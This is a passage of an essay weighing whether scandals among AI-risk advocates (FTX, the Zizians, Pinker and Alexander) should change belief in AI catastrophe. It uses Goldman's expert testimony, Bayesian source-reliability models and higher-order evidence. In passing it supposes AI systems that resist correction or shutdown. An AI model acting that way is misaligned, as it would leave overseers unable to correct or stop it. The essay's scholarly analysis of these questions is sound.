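When FTX collapsed in November 2022, leading effective altruists said that the movement's ideas were sound and that people had failed to follow them. William MacAskill resigned as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Before the facts were clear or any court had heard the case, he wrote that if those involved had committed fraud, "they entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He also pointed to earlier writing from within the movement that stressed honesty and ordinary moral limits.

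Robert Wiblin, who hosted a podcast for an EA careers organisation, likewise said that "no plausible ethics" allows a trader to cover losses by gambling with other people's money (quoted in Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist*). Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that fraud "is not something that we ever support".

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged the behaviour or provided "a convenient rationalization" for it, and that "either is bad". Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported his post alongside MacAskill's condemnation.

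The reply contains two defences, and Moskovitz's objection applies to only one of them. The first is that the principles forbid fraud, so Bankman-Fried can't have been following them. This is a claim about ethics, and it invites the suspicion that any movement could excuse itself by saying that whoever disgraces it was never a true member. MacAskill's best answer was that the movement had condemned this sort of conduct in print before anyone needed the excuse. But a published principle can still have little influence on people, as Ellison's account of Bankman-Fried's ethics suggests.

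The second defence is that even if the movement's ethics did help to produce a fraud, people can have a bad theory about how to act and still be right about machines. Moskovitz thought EA carried some blame, but he kept funding AI safety work. So his objection doesn't defeat this defence, which is the one that matters for the catastrophe claim.

MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (April 2024) collects the "updates and lessons" he drew from the fraud. These lessons are consistent with his earlier denial that the principles were to blame, because a person can learn a lot about whom to trust with money, or how to supervise a charity, without changing how likely they think AI is to be dangerous.

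### Pinker and Alexander

Four years later, a public quarrel centred on the same distinction between ideas and people. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, has been sceptical of AI doomsday scenarios since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the rationalist community's best-known bloggers, used X to challenge Pinker to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous".

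Pinker declined. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) wrote that debates before an audience reward zingers and dominance. He stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. But he denied ever calling Alexander names, and said that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

Alexander also complained, in another post that Pinker quotes, that Pinker's main contributions had been to say, "or to boost other people saying", that people fear AI only because they are male, or that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Being male or living unconventionally is not misconduct and has no bearing on how machines behave. Pinker replied that his main contribution had been arguments about AI, which he listed.

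Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, in which he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He addressed Pinker's arguments first, "out of obligation", and the question of honour afterwards. Pinker (2026) responded at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He traced the dispute to some social-media posts that had provoked Alexander, and repeated that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

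Alexander and Pinker both appeal to the rule that critics should attack ideas, not people. Alexander objects to the remarks about men and lifestyles because they attack people, and Pinker defends himself by saying that he attacked only ideas. Their descriptions of Pinker's record could both be largely right, since someone can write mostly about ideas and still pass on other people's insults.

Alexander's letter also shows how hard the rule is to follow. It reviews Pinker's doubts about language models in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and says that each new generation proved him wrong. This argument is about Pinker himself, but by Walton's standard it is fair to use against his forecasts, because a run of bad predictions is a reason to discount the next one. It doesn't refute Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers that separately,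 with evidence that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, animals and AI systems.

Alexander once had a stricter rule. In his earlier essay *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, quoted in a collection headed *Steven Pinker*, he addressed people who had lost respect for Pinker over his views on AI. He told them that respect didn't matter, and that they should treat Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas, opinions, and arguments" and evaluate what came out.

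### Readers who cannot check everything

Judging a thinker's claims without considering their character works well for someone who can test those claims. Most people who worry about AI have never run an experiment on a language model, and some of the relevant evidence is inside companies that don't publish it. They have to take at least some premises on trust, and for those premises it matters who is speaking. Lander University's logic text *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* treats a witness's good character as evidence on whether to accept their testimony.

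Even a reader who could verify every premise would still have to trust the author not to have left out relevant evidence. The case for AI risk is an argument about probabilities, so unlike a valid proof, it can be weakened by a new fact even if all its premises are correct. An advocate who wanted to frighten people could report ten true findings and omit an eleventh that suggested the risk was lower, and checking the ten would not reveal the omission.

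The remedy is to read opponents as well. Pinker and Alexander each have good reason to look for what the other leaves out. The more hostile scrutiny an argument has had, the less it matters whether its first author was honest. AI risk has had a lot of it, which helps the defenders' case considerably but not completely, since outside critics can't point to a result that a company has kept to itself.

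The defenders also rely on facts about people. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. He adds that Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. He also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

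Alexander was answering people who say that AI companies invented the danger to make money. Facts about motives are a proper reply to that accusation, and the survey is good evidence that people with nothing to sell are worried too. But many readers will also take the survey and the Turing Award as reasons to believe in the danger itself. That inference is sensible, because these researchers know more about AI systems than most people do, but a defender who invites it is offering testimony.

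Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, says he isn't worried. Alexander gives him one bracketed sentence, which also mentions that he runs a $3 billion AI company. This detail is a small circumstantial ad hominem because it invites readers to suspect self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is a mistake to rely on just some authorities when they disagree. The survey is better evidence than the two famous names because it also counted researchers who put the risk low.

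Other defenders attack the critics' motives more directly. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, objects to critics who "follow the money" to dismiss AI safety as a paid campaign. He then makes the same kind of argument against the critics, saying that industry insiders and political groups with "less-than-pure motivations" are spreading the criticism. He may well be right about who is paying, and he concedes that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too, but neither side's funding can show whether AI is dangerous.

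In 1824 Jeremy Bentham described the trick of drawing attention "from the measure to the man". He saw that a politician's bad character can discredit a measure he supports, and that his good character can lend undeserved weight to his opposition to one. Likewise, a defender who says that Hinton's standing makes the warning about AI more credible can't also say that facts about the people giving it never matter, and has to accept that their misconduct can make it less credible.

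Misconduct by advocates need not count for much. Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction is evidence that he was dishonest, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of Hinton's expertise, such as his Turing Award. Discrediting an advocate also removes support for the claim that AI is dangerous without providing evidence against it. Someone who feared AI purely because Bankman-Fried did should therefore return to whatever they thought before they heard of him, which may not have been that AI is safe. How far anyone else's confidence that AI is dangerous should fall depends on how much of it came from the word of people who have since proved untrustworthy.

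## The view that misconduct makes the advocates' word worth less

Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone can't check the claim themselves, so they decide how frightened to be largely by deciding whom to believe. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) describes a worker at an American public hospital who had a panic attack about AI. She told a colleague, Duncan's father-in-law, that she wasn't sure she should even try to have children. For someone like her, it matters a good deal whether the people giving the warning are honest and know what they are talking about.

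### How outsiders judge experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. By a novice he meant someone who has no opinions on the subject, or none that she trusts enough to use. Many of an expert's premises are "esoteric", his word for statements whose truth an outsider can't check. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thought novices could do better, and listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

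- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each one answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts' competence, such as degrees and professional qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Misconduct is most relevant to interests and biases. Goldman wrote that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's credibility suffers badly. Interests can also distort what honest people conclude. He cited a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An interest gives someone a motive to mislead, and past misconduct is evidence that he acts on such motives. If two advocates earn the same salary from AI safety work and one of them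 has cheated people for money, that one deserves less trust.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special way of knowing. AI risk advocates have a record of this kind, since they expected very powerful AI when few others took the idea seriously. Duncan grants that progress in AI made them look prescient, but he replies that being right about how powerful a technology will become isn't the same as being right about what it will do. Many people in 1995 correctly expected the internet to be enormous, and some were just as sure that it would bring a golden age of informed democracy. A novice also can't wait to see whether a prediction of human extinction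 comes true, as she can with an eclipse, because nobody would be alive to check it if it did.

Duncan also complains that estimates such as Hubinger's, of more than 10% within a decade, have no base rate behind them, and calls them "vibes with a percent sign". If he is right, a listener who adopts Hubinger's number has no calculation to check and is relying entirely on Hubinger's judgment.

Some philosophers doubt that outsiders can judge experts well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute on its merits, but argues that judging the experts won't reliably leave novices with better-justified beliefs either. The worry seems especially apt here because newspapers report fraud and sex scandals in detail, while outsiders can hardly see who is good at predicting what AI systems will do. Outsiders may therefore give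 the scandals too much weight.

### Duncan's two essays

Duncan had argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), published eight days after Coxon resigned, that to judge how serious the warning is, "we need to understand the people who are making it". He traces the loudest warnings to a single internet subculture, about 25 years old, whose former members now work at AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that decide what counts as AI safety. Friendships, grants and love affairs connect these organisations. Some of what he describes is misconduct, such as the deaths linked to the Zizians and workshops that former participants call coercive. Other things he describes are only strange, such as a ritual about human extinction at a Berkeley music hall in December 2025, where a choir of 28 performed for nearly 500 people and the organiser told the audience that he didn't think "we're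 gonna make it".

Many readers objected that the essay was one long ad hominem argument. Duncan replied in October by separating two claims. When people say they should be trusted to keep AI safe, he thinks looking into their past is "a reference check". He argues on the merits against the other claim, that AI will very probably kill everyone. He thinks extinction by AI, like a planet-killing asteroid, deserves somebody's attention but is too improbable to organise a civilisation's policies around.

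So by October, even Duncan was not claiming that the advocates' conduct refuted their warning. The view that misconduct makes testimony worth less goes a little further than Duncan's position, because it also applies the reference check to the catastrophe claim for any listener who accepts that claim on someone's word.

### A model of an unreliable source

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out how far a scientist should believe a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. Philosophers also use their model for human witnesses. In its simplest form it needs three numbers:

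- *h* is the listener's credence in the claim before she hears the source, which statisticians call the prior.
- *r* is the chance that the source is reliable.
- *a* is the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway.

A reliable source always asserts the claim if it is true and never asserts it if it is false. An unreliable source pays no attention to the truth, like someone tossing a weighted coin. If the claim is true, the listener will therefore hear it with probability r + a(1 − r), because the source is either reliable or is unreliable and happens to say it anyway. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source will assert it, and the probability is a(1 − r). Combining these with the prior gives her credence after hearing the claim:

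h(r + a(1 − r)) / [h(r + a(1 − r)) + (1 − h)a(1 − r)]

Take a listener whose credence in the catastrophe claim is 0.1. (This is her credence that the danger is real, which is different from the chance of the catastrophe itself.) Suppose that an unreliable advocate is as likely as not to give the warning, so that a = 0.5. Her credence after hearing one advocate depends on how far she trusts him:

| Chance that the advocate is reliable (r) | Chance of hearing the warning if the claim is true | Chance of hearing it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
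|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |

If she trusted the advocate at 0.8 and then learns that his word is worthless, her credence should drop from 0.50 to 0.10. That large a drop matters for people who believed in the danger on one person's word. But it only returns her to her prior, because learning that a source is worthless is not evidence that the claim is false. Her prior might also be much higher than 0.10. If she had already followed the argument about machines that resist correction and found it fairly convincing, she might have started at 0.4, and losing the advocate would return her to that level.

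The value of a also matters. An advocate whose job, friends and reputation all depend on the warning might give it whether or not it was true, which would put a close to 1. With r at 0.4, his warning would raise her credence only to 0.16. If an unreliable source would hardly ever make the claim, so that a is 0.1, the same r would raise her credence to 0.46. This is why giving up his Anthropic shares helped Coxon's credibility, since few people would do that to spread something they didn't believe. But it helped less than it might seem to, because unreliable sources include sincere people who are mistaken, and they will also give up money for their beliefs.

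A surprising claim also gives the listener evidence about its source. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, imagine a woman who sees an acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccines cause autism. She should trust the acquaintance less. If she used to think him very reliable, she should also become somewhat less sure that the claim is false. In the example with r at 0.8, the warning raises the listener's credence to 0.50 and lowers her trust in the advocate from 0.8 to about 0.44. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in the catastrophe claim would still trust the advocate at 0.8. People who find the warning far-fetched therefore have reason to trust the advocates less even before any misconduct comes to light. They shouldn't lower their credence in the claim again for that reason, because the 0.50 already accounts for it. News of misconduct is new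 information, so they should then recalculate with a lower r.

Low trust also limits how far dramatic evidence can change a listener's mind. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that ever stronger evidence from a fully reliable source pushes belief towards certainty, while strengthening the evidence from a partly reliable source soon stops making much difference. If r is 0.4 and a is 0.5, the likelihood ratio can't go above 2.3, however alarming the experiment an advocate describes, because the listener has to allow for the possibility that it didn't happen that way. An advocate with a damaged reputation can get round this limit by publishing the data and letting other people repeat the experiment.

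Real people are neither perfectly reliable nor completely random, and Merdes and colleagues defend the model only as a minimal one for a listener who knows little about how a source forms his views. The model also assumes that the source's reliability is unrelated to whether the claim is true. That assumption is reasonable for a blogger or a donor, but less so for the head of an AI company, whose dishonesty might itself make a catastrophe more likely.

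### When a source is evidence for the opposite

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a warning can never lower the listener's belief in the danger below her prior, because the worst source the model allows is a random one. A warning would be evidence against the danger only if the source were more likely to give it when the danger wasn't real than when it was. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, call such a source anti-reliable. Their example is a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another, which a wary buyer takes as a sign that the other car is better. The buyer's inference works only if the dealer knows which car is better and gains by saying the opposite. If he praised every car, his praise would give the buyer no evidence either way.

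An anti-reliable AI risk advocate would have to know whether the danger was real and be more inclined to warn people if it wasn't. It is hard to think of anyone who fits. A company that talked about extinction to impress investors would probably do so whether or not the danger was real, so its warnings would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A swindler who knows little about AI can't reliably steer people away from the truth, because he doesn't know whether the danger is real.

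Faked evidence could count against the danger, however. Suppose a safety group were caught inventing an experiment in which an AI system resisted being switched off. People with genuine results have less need to invent them, so the discovery would suggest that the group had none. If the group would fake results 20% of the time when it lacked genuine ones and 5% when it had them, the discovery would lower a listener's confidence that it had genuine results from 50% to 20%. Her confidence in the danger should fall too, though by less, because the danger could be real even if this group had failed to find evidence of it.

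Advocates can produce evidence against their own claim without any misconduct. If well-funded researchers who badly wanted to find dangerous behaviour searched for years and found very little, that would be a reason to think AI is safer.

### Which misconduct lowers trust on this subject

Someone's word about AI can be worthless because he is dishonest or because he doesn't know the subject. Goldman describes a person resting in a parked car with closed eyes who hears somebody nearby name the make and colour of each passing car. It seems reasonable to believe the speaker until the listener looks up and sees that he is blindfolded. The speaker might be sincere, but he isn't in a position to know.

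A reliable source has to be both honest and competent, so r is roughly the chance that he is competent multiplied by the chance that he is honest. Suppose both chances are 0.9 for an AI researcher. Then r is 0.81, and his warning raises a listener's credence from 0.10 to 0.51. If a scandal cuts his chance of being honest to 0.1, r falls to 0.09 and her credence to 0.12. Bankman-Fried was much less like this researcher than like a donor with only a 0.1 chance of being competent on AI. That donor's warning would have raised her credence to 0.12 at most, so the same scandal would lower it by at most 0.02.

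The two failings also call for different precautions. A dishonest expert usually distorts the truth in his own favor, so listeners can look at what he gains and ask to see his data. An honest but incompetent expert may be wrong in either direction, and knowing who pays him won't help much, but he will usually explain how he reached his conclusion, so other people can find the mistake.

Lying about evidence damages an advocate's credibility the most, because a researcher who makes up results about AI has shown that he can't be trusted on the subject. Leaving out inconvenient results is nearly as bad. None of the main scandals involves an advocate faking research to make AI look dangerous. The closest is Toner's allegation that Altman gave OpenAI's directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is true, listeners should discount what he says about his own company's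 safety and be as suspicious of his reassurances as of his warnings.

Financial deceit is less directly relevant. It shows that someone will mislead people who depend on him, but how likely he is to mislead them about AI depends on why he did it. A man who lies only to get rich has little reason to lie about a danger if doing so earns him nothing. If Ellison was right that Bankman-Fried saw no real place for rules like "don't lie", he might have lied about anything. Even then, his dishonesty would matter most where nobody could check what he said. Researchers can test a claim about how AI systems behave, but a donor often has to take a charity's word that his money will reduce the danger. Fraud by an advocate is therefore a stronger reason to doubt some of the practical premises in the priority case than to doubt the catastrophe claim.

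Private abuse is a good reason to keep someone away from junior staff, but it is only weak evidence that he misreports experiments. The evidence is stronger if he lied to investigators or got friends to lie for him. Duncan instead argues from CFAR's mishandling of abuse accusations that people who couldn't build working safeguards "inside their own living rooms" shouldn't write them for everyone else. This charge of incompetence at running institutions has some force against people who want to run new ones, but being bad at handling complaints doesn't make someone bad at predicting what an AI will do.

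Violence like the attack on Altman's house suggests terrible judgment more than dishonesty, and probably few people had relied on the attacker's opinion of AI risk.

Mere oddity should hardly lower r. Singing about the end of the world in a Berkeley music hall is, if anything, evidence of sincerity. An odd belief matters if other people can check it and it turns out to be wrong, because the error is evidence about the person's competence. Writing *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which Duncan says the rationalists used to attract recruits, isn't an error of that kind. The songs and stories may show that many of the people giving the warning learned it in the same place.

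### Witnesses who learned from one another

A warning from many people normally counts for more than a warning from one. If five advocates formed their views separately, each with r at 0.4 and a at 0.5, each warning would multiply the listener's odds by 2.3, and the five together would raise her credence from 0.10 to 0.88.

Goldman shows when this multiplication goes wrong. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The likelihood ratio for hearing a claim from both the guru and a follower is the guru's own ratio multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is the chance that the follower agrees with the guru if the claim is true, divided by the chance that he agrees if it is false. A slavish follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who adopts 40% of the guru's true opinions and 40% of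 his false ones, since 0.4 divided by 0.4 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

The second witness adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first one is right than when the first one is wrong. He might have run his own experiments, or he might have learned the argument from the first witness, looked for objections that the first had missed, and found that they failed. So people who learned the case for AI risk from a rationalist blog can still count as extra witnesses if they would have noticed a serious mistake in the argument.

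In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle about dependent witnesses isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might add some evidence if, for example, he chose his teacher after comparing several teachers' records, since it would then be a sign that this teacher had a good record. But that would be weaker evidence than a fresh look at the subject, and his agreement would count for little if he chose the teacher because his friends had.

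A source who checks a claim again also gives listeners more evidence than one who only repeats it. Bovens and Hartmann compare a second reading from the same instrument with a reading from a new one. On the same figures, two matching readings from one source raise the listener's credence to 0.29, and agreement between two independent sources raises it to 0.38. An AI researcher who runs a new experiment provides a second reading from the same source, but if she only gives another interview about the old experiment, her listeners' credence should stay at 0.21.

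If all five advocates were reflecting one source, the listener should also stay at 0.21 instead of going to 0.88. The number of independent witnesses to AI risk is between one and the number of people who have signed statements about it, and Duncan thinks it is much smaller than it looks. Someone in the San Francisco Bay Area who works closely with 150 people and changes jobs every two to four years will have had about 600 colleagues after a decade. If each of them has 600 more, the total is 360,000, roughly the region's whole engineering workforce. He admits that these circles overlap, and says the calculation therefore overstates how far one person's contacts reach and understates how interconnected a small scene can be. In his view, oversight by people from such a pool is "independent in name only".

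People who know each other can still form their own views, and engineers who share an office disagree about AI all the time. Duncan's point is more convincing for particular relationships. If a company's safety researcher is dating someone at the organisation that evaluates the company's models, the evaluator may be slow to report a problem, and a favourable evaluation adds little to what the company has already said. Hinton and Bengio look more independent because they came to the subject through their own work on neural networks, though they may have picked up some of the arguments from others. Even people who have never met can make the same mistake if they share a faulty method.

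How much one person's disgrace matters depends on who learned from him. If one of the five independent advocates turns out to be a fraud, the listener's credence falls from 0.88 to 0.77, and the testimony of the other four counts as much as before. If all five had taken their view from one source, her credence would fall back to 0.10 if that source were disgraced, but would not change if a follower were. Few people can have learned the case for AI risk from Bankman-Fried or LaSota. Proof that one of the writers who first persuaded everyone else had faked his evidence would weaken belief in the case far more, mostly among people who had never checked his arguments.

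## The view that misconduct exposes faulty reasoning

Someone who has worked through the case for AI risk herself, and took nobody's word for it, might think that a scandal among its advocates can't affect her confidence. Critics who suspect the advocates' reasoning disagree. They think the scandals are evidence about how she and the advocates both think, and that the case may seem convincing to her only because she has picked up the same bad habits. Their argument has four steps:

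1. Effective altruists and rationalists reached their conclusions about AI through certain habits of thought. They trust long chains of argument, put numbers on things nobody has measured, and override common sense when an argument seems to require it.
2. The same habits helped to produce disasters such as the FTX fraud and the deaths linked to the Zizians.
3. So the habits are unreliable.
4. Conclusions that people reach through unreliable habits deserve less confidence, and these include the conclusions about AI.

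These habits are easy to find in the usual case for worry. It runs through several steps, from companies building very capable systems to people failing to stop one that has the wrong goal. If there are five steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is 59%. At 80% a step, it is 33%. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily miss how much doubt has built up. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is an estimate for something that has never happened, and the idea that software might kill everyone goes against common sense. Relying on these habits doesn't make the conclusion wrong, so the critics need the second step of their argument to show that the habits lead people astray.

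### Matthews on FTX

Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) appeared a month after FTX collapsed. Its author, Dylan Matthews, is an effective altruist, and his section of Vox had accepted a $200,000 grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. He rejected several popular explanations, including longtermism, reliance on billionaires and earning to give. He blamed the movement's culture, in particular "the dominance of philosophy" and a utilitarianism without guardrails.

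Academic philosophers have professional reasons to defend surprising positions and to follow a theory to its conclusions. Matthews thinks this work is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for policy. He gives the example of a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people who want to maximize total happiness should make colonizing the galaxy a priority. The paper explores what a theory implies, and the theory may be badly wrong. According to Matthews, the boundary between this kind of exploration and real decisions gradually disappeared as philosophers gained influence in the movement and it received billions of dollars.

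In philosophy, "biting the bullet" means accepting an ugly implication of a theory instead of giving the theory up. Utilitarianism, for example, seems to recommend killing one healthy person to provide organs for several dying ones. Matthews thinks such a conclusion is a reason to change the theory, or at least to look for a better way of applying it, since nobody would go to a hospital that did this.

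Bankman-Fried readily accepted the counterintuitive implications of his reasoning. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would repeatedly take a bet like the coin flip Ellison described, with a 51% chance each time of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each round looks worthwhile by expected value, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about 1 in 840. Matthews saw the same double-or-nothing thinking in a then-unconfirmed account of an Alameda staff meeting. Ellison reportedly told staff that she and Bankman-Fried had had to choose between letting Alameda default and raiding FTX customers' funds to save it.

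Matthews therefore supports the second step of the critics' argument but not the fourth. He calls it "very reasonable" to think that humanity must regulate technologies powerful enough to destroy it, though he accepts that people should dispute the factual assumptions behind particular grants. He looked at what the movement's big donors had spent on pandemics and AI, and doubted that things had gone wrong there.

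He also attributes the disaster partly to poor controls, which have little to do with philosophy. Nothing separated Bankman-Fried's charities from Bankman-Fried himself, and FTX's new chief executive, who had helped to clean up after Enron, called its mismanagement the worst he had seen. A company with proper accounts and an independent board might have survived a founder with strange views about gambling. To the extent that poor controls explain the disaster, it is weaker evidence about how effective altruists reason.

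### Brennan on the rationalist groups

Ozy Brennan's August 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* examines the habits more closely. Brennan, a rationalist, spoke to ten people associated with groups on the edges of the community, along with others who knew its early years. Some were former partners or friends of Brennan's. This closeness made people talk frankly but makes the sample a poor guide to the community as a whole.

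The essay counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Besides the Zizians, it describes Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader faces allegations of rape and coercion, and Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Some of Leverage's researchers came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through subconscious signals. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

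Academics who study abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as secondary and look to isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader for the real causes. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause in their groups. Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. The Zizians had argued for this version seriously for years before anyone died. Brennan admits that this account is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview, and the courts have not yet decided the murder charges.

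Brennan traces the trouble partly to two qualities that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", or noticing what a belief implies and acting on it. The other is "agency", or pursuing one's goals even if that means acting unusually or breaking rules. Most people who hear a clever argument for a strange conclusion carry on as before, which protects them if the argument is bad. Someone with both qualities lacks that protection. Distrust of mainstream experts makes things worse when it leads people to look for someone wiser to follow. Rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others", the AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan, "but not to the typical authorities".

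Brennan advises readers to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is permissible or that one thing matters so much that nothing else does. Some advocates do treat AI as the only thing that matters. But the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't imply this, since a person can believe it and still care about malaria.

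The interviews also showed that the groups that went wrong spent their time differently from those that didn't. People at Benton House, an early rationalist group house, learned to drive, got programming jobs and wrote blog posts. The Leverage team that developed a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal too. The groups that did badly spent up to ten hours at a stretch discussing human psychology and one another's feelings. Brennan adds that rationalists have most clearly been right about external events, not human nature. If so, their habits are most dangerous when they can't check their beliefs against anything outside the group. Researchers can soon check a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do next year, but with a forecast of extinction they can test only some of the steps that lead to it.

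### Higher-order evidence

Philosophers use the idea of higher-order evidence to explain why facts about a thinker might matter even to someone who has followed an argument herself. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is, rather than about its subject. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient, prescribes treatment and then learns from a nurse that he himself has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor should be less sure of the diagnosis until he has rechecked it, even though his tiredness isn't one of the patient's symptoms.

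In another of Christensen's cases, researchers give a volunteer a practice puzzle: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what follows? The volunteer correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. The researchers then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel perfectly normal. Christensen thinks the volunteer's confidence should drop dramatically, even if he happens to be one of the 20% who are immune. The volunteer has seen videos of drugged people expressing extreme confidence in absurd answers, so his own feeling of certainty is very weak evidence that he is right.

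Critics of AI risk advocates are in effect telling them that their coffee was drugged. This kind of evidence affects only some of the people who have it. A friend who solved the puzzle without drinking the coffee can know about the drug and still be certain that Ferdinand is not a bull. Similarly, proof that rationalist habits are faulty would give people who reasoned that way a reason to lose confidence, but it wouldn't give one to a neural network researcher who reached the same view by a different route.

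#### The independence principle

In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen tries to say exactly what the volunteer should do. He imagines Alicia, who draws a conclusion from two reliable facts about some people's birthdays and is 99% sure of it. She then learns that somebody slipped her a drug. When people on this drug become highly confident of an answer to such a problem, they are wrong 30% of the time, and Alicia's own past record on it is just as bad. Her credence in her conclusion should therefore fall to about 70%.

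She can't avoid this by arguing that her conclusion follows from the facts, that she reached it, and that the drug therefore left her unharmed, because that argument relies on the reasoning in doubt. The independence principle requires her to judge her reliability without relying on that reasoning. She has to ask how often people in her condition are right when they are this sure.

A rationalist who accepts the principle can't defend the community's habits of reasoning by telling critics that the arguments about AI are plainly good. But she can appeal to facts about the kind of reasoning involved. Alicia could keep her confidence if her drug had no effect on problems about people whose names begin with K or L, and all the people in her problem had such names. A rationalist might likewise have evidence that the community's habits fail on ethics and psychology but work on technology.

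Christensen also points out that evidence of bad reasoning doesn't always lower a credence. A hiker who puts the chance of rain at 50% and learns that she is usually too optimistic about the weather should raise her estimate. Bankman-Fried took the chance of ruin too lightly. If people who estimate the risk from AI share that fault, their estimates are too low.

#### Kelly and Lasonen-Aarnio

Thomas Kelly objects that requiring people to set aside their original evidence makes rationality too easy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*. Suppose someone reasons badly, learns that she might be impaired and adopts a middling level of confidence. If she must now ignore the evidence she mishandled, her mistake no longer seems to count against her rationality. Christensen replies that a person who got every step right is still more rational than she is.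 Kelly later held that people should weigh their total evidence, which seems the better guide for AI. People who doubt the advocates' habits should still have more confidence in a strong argument than in a weak one.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's objection is more radical. The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with Aisha, a pilot who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying so high that lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning, and she knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time. Her gauges and maps still support her answer, so she can't follow two rules of good thinking at once: to believe what her evidence supports and not to rely on impaired reasoning.

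Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that allowing for this kind of doubt requires a two-tier theory of justification. Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* summarises the rest of her case, which is that such a theory then seems unable to avoid dilemmas like Aisha's. Even if the rule about impaired reasoning took priority, Aisha could have reason to doubt that rule too, and would then need another to tell her what to do. Either this goes on forever, or it stops at a rule that applies whatever doubts she has about it. If some rule can have that status, the rule about following the evidence might as well have it from the start.

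Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence. Many philosophers find this combination absurd. Sophie Horowitz points out that a pilot who reasoned this way on many flights could count each of her answers as correct and conclude from that record that she had never been impaired. A community could fool itself in the same way if it used its own conclusions to judge whether its predictions were correct.

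Whoever is right about the theory, few people would want to be Aisha's passengers, and she should radio her figures to someone on the ground to check. Similarly, people outside the AI risk community can check the argument for prioritizing AI risk. Some have, including Hinton and Mitchell, who disagree with each other.

### When a belief's causes should shake it

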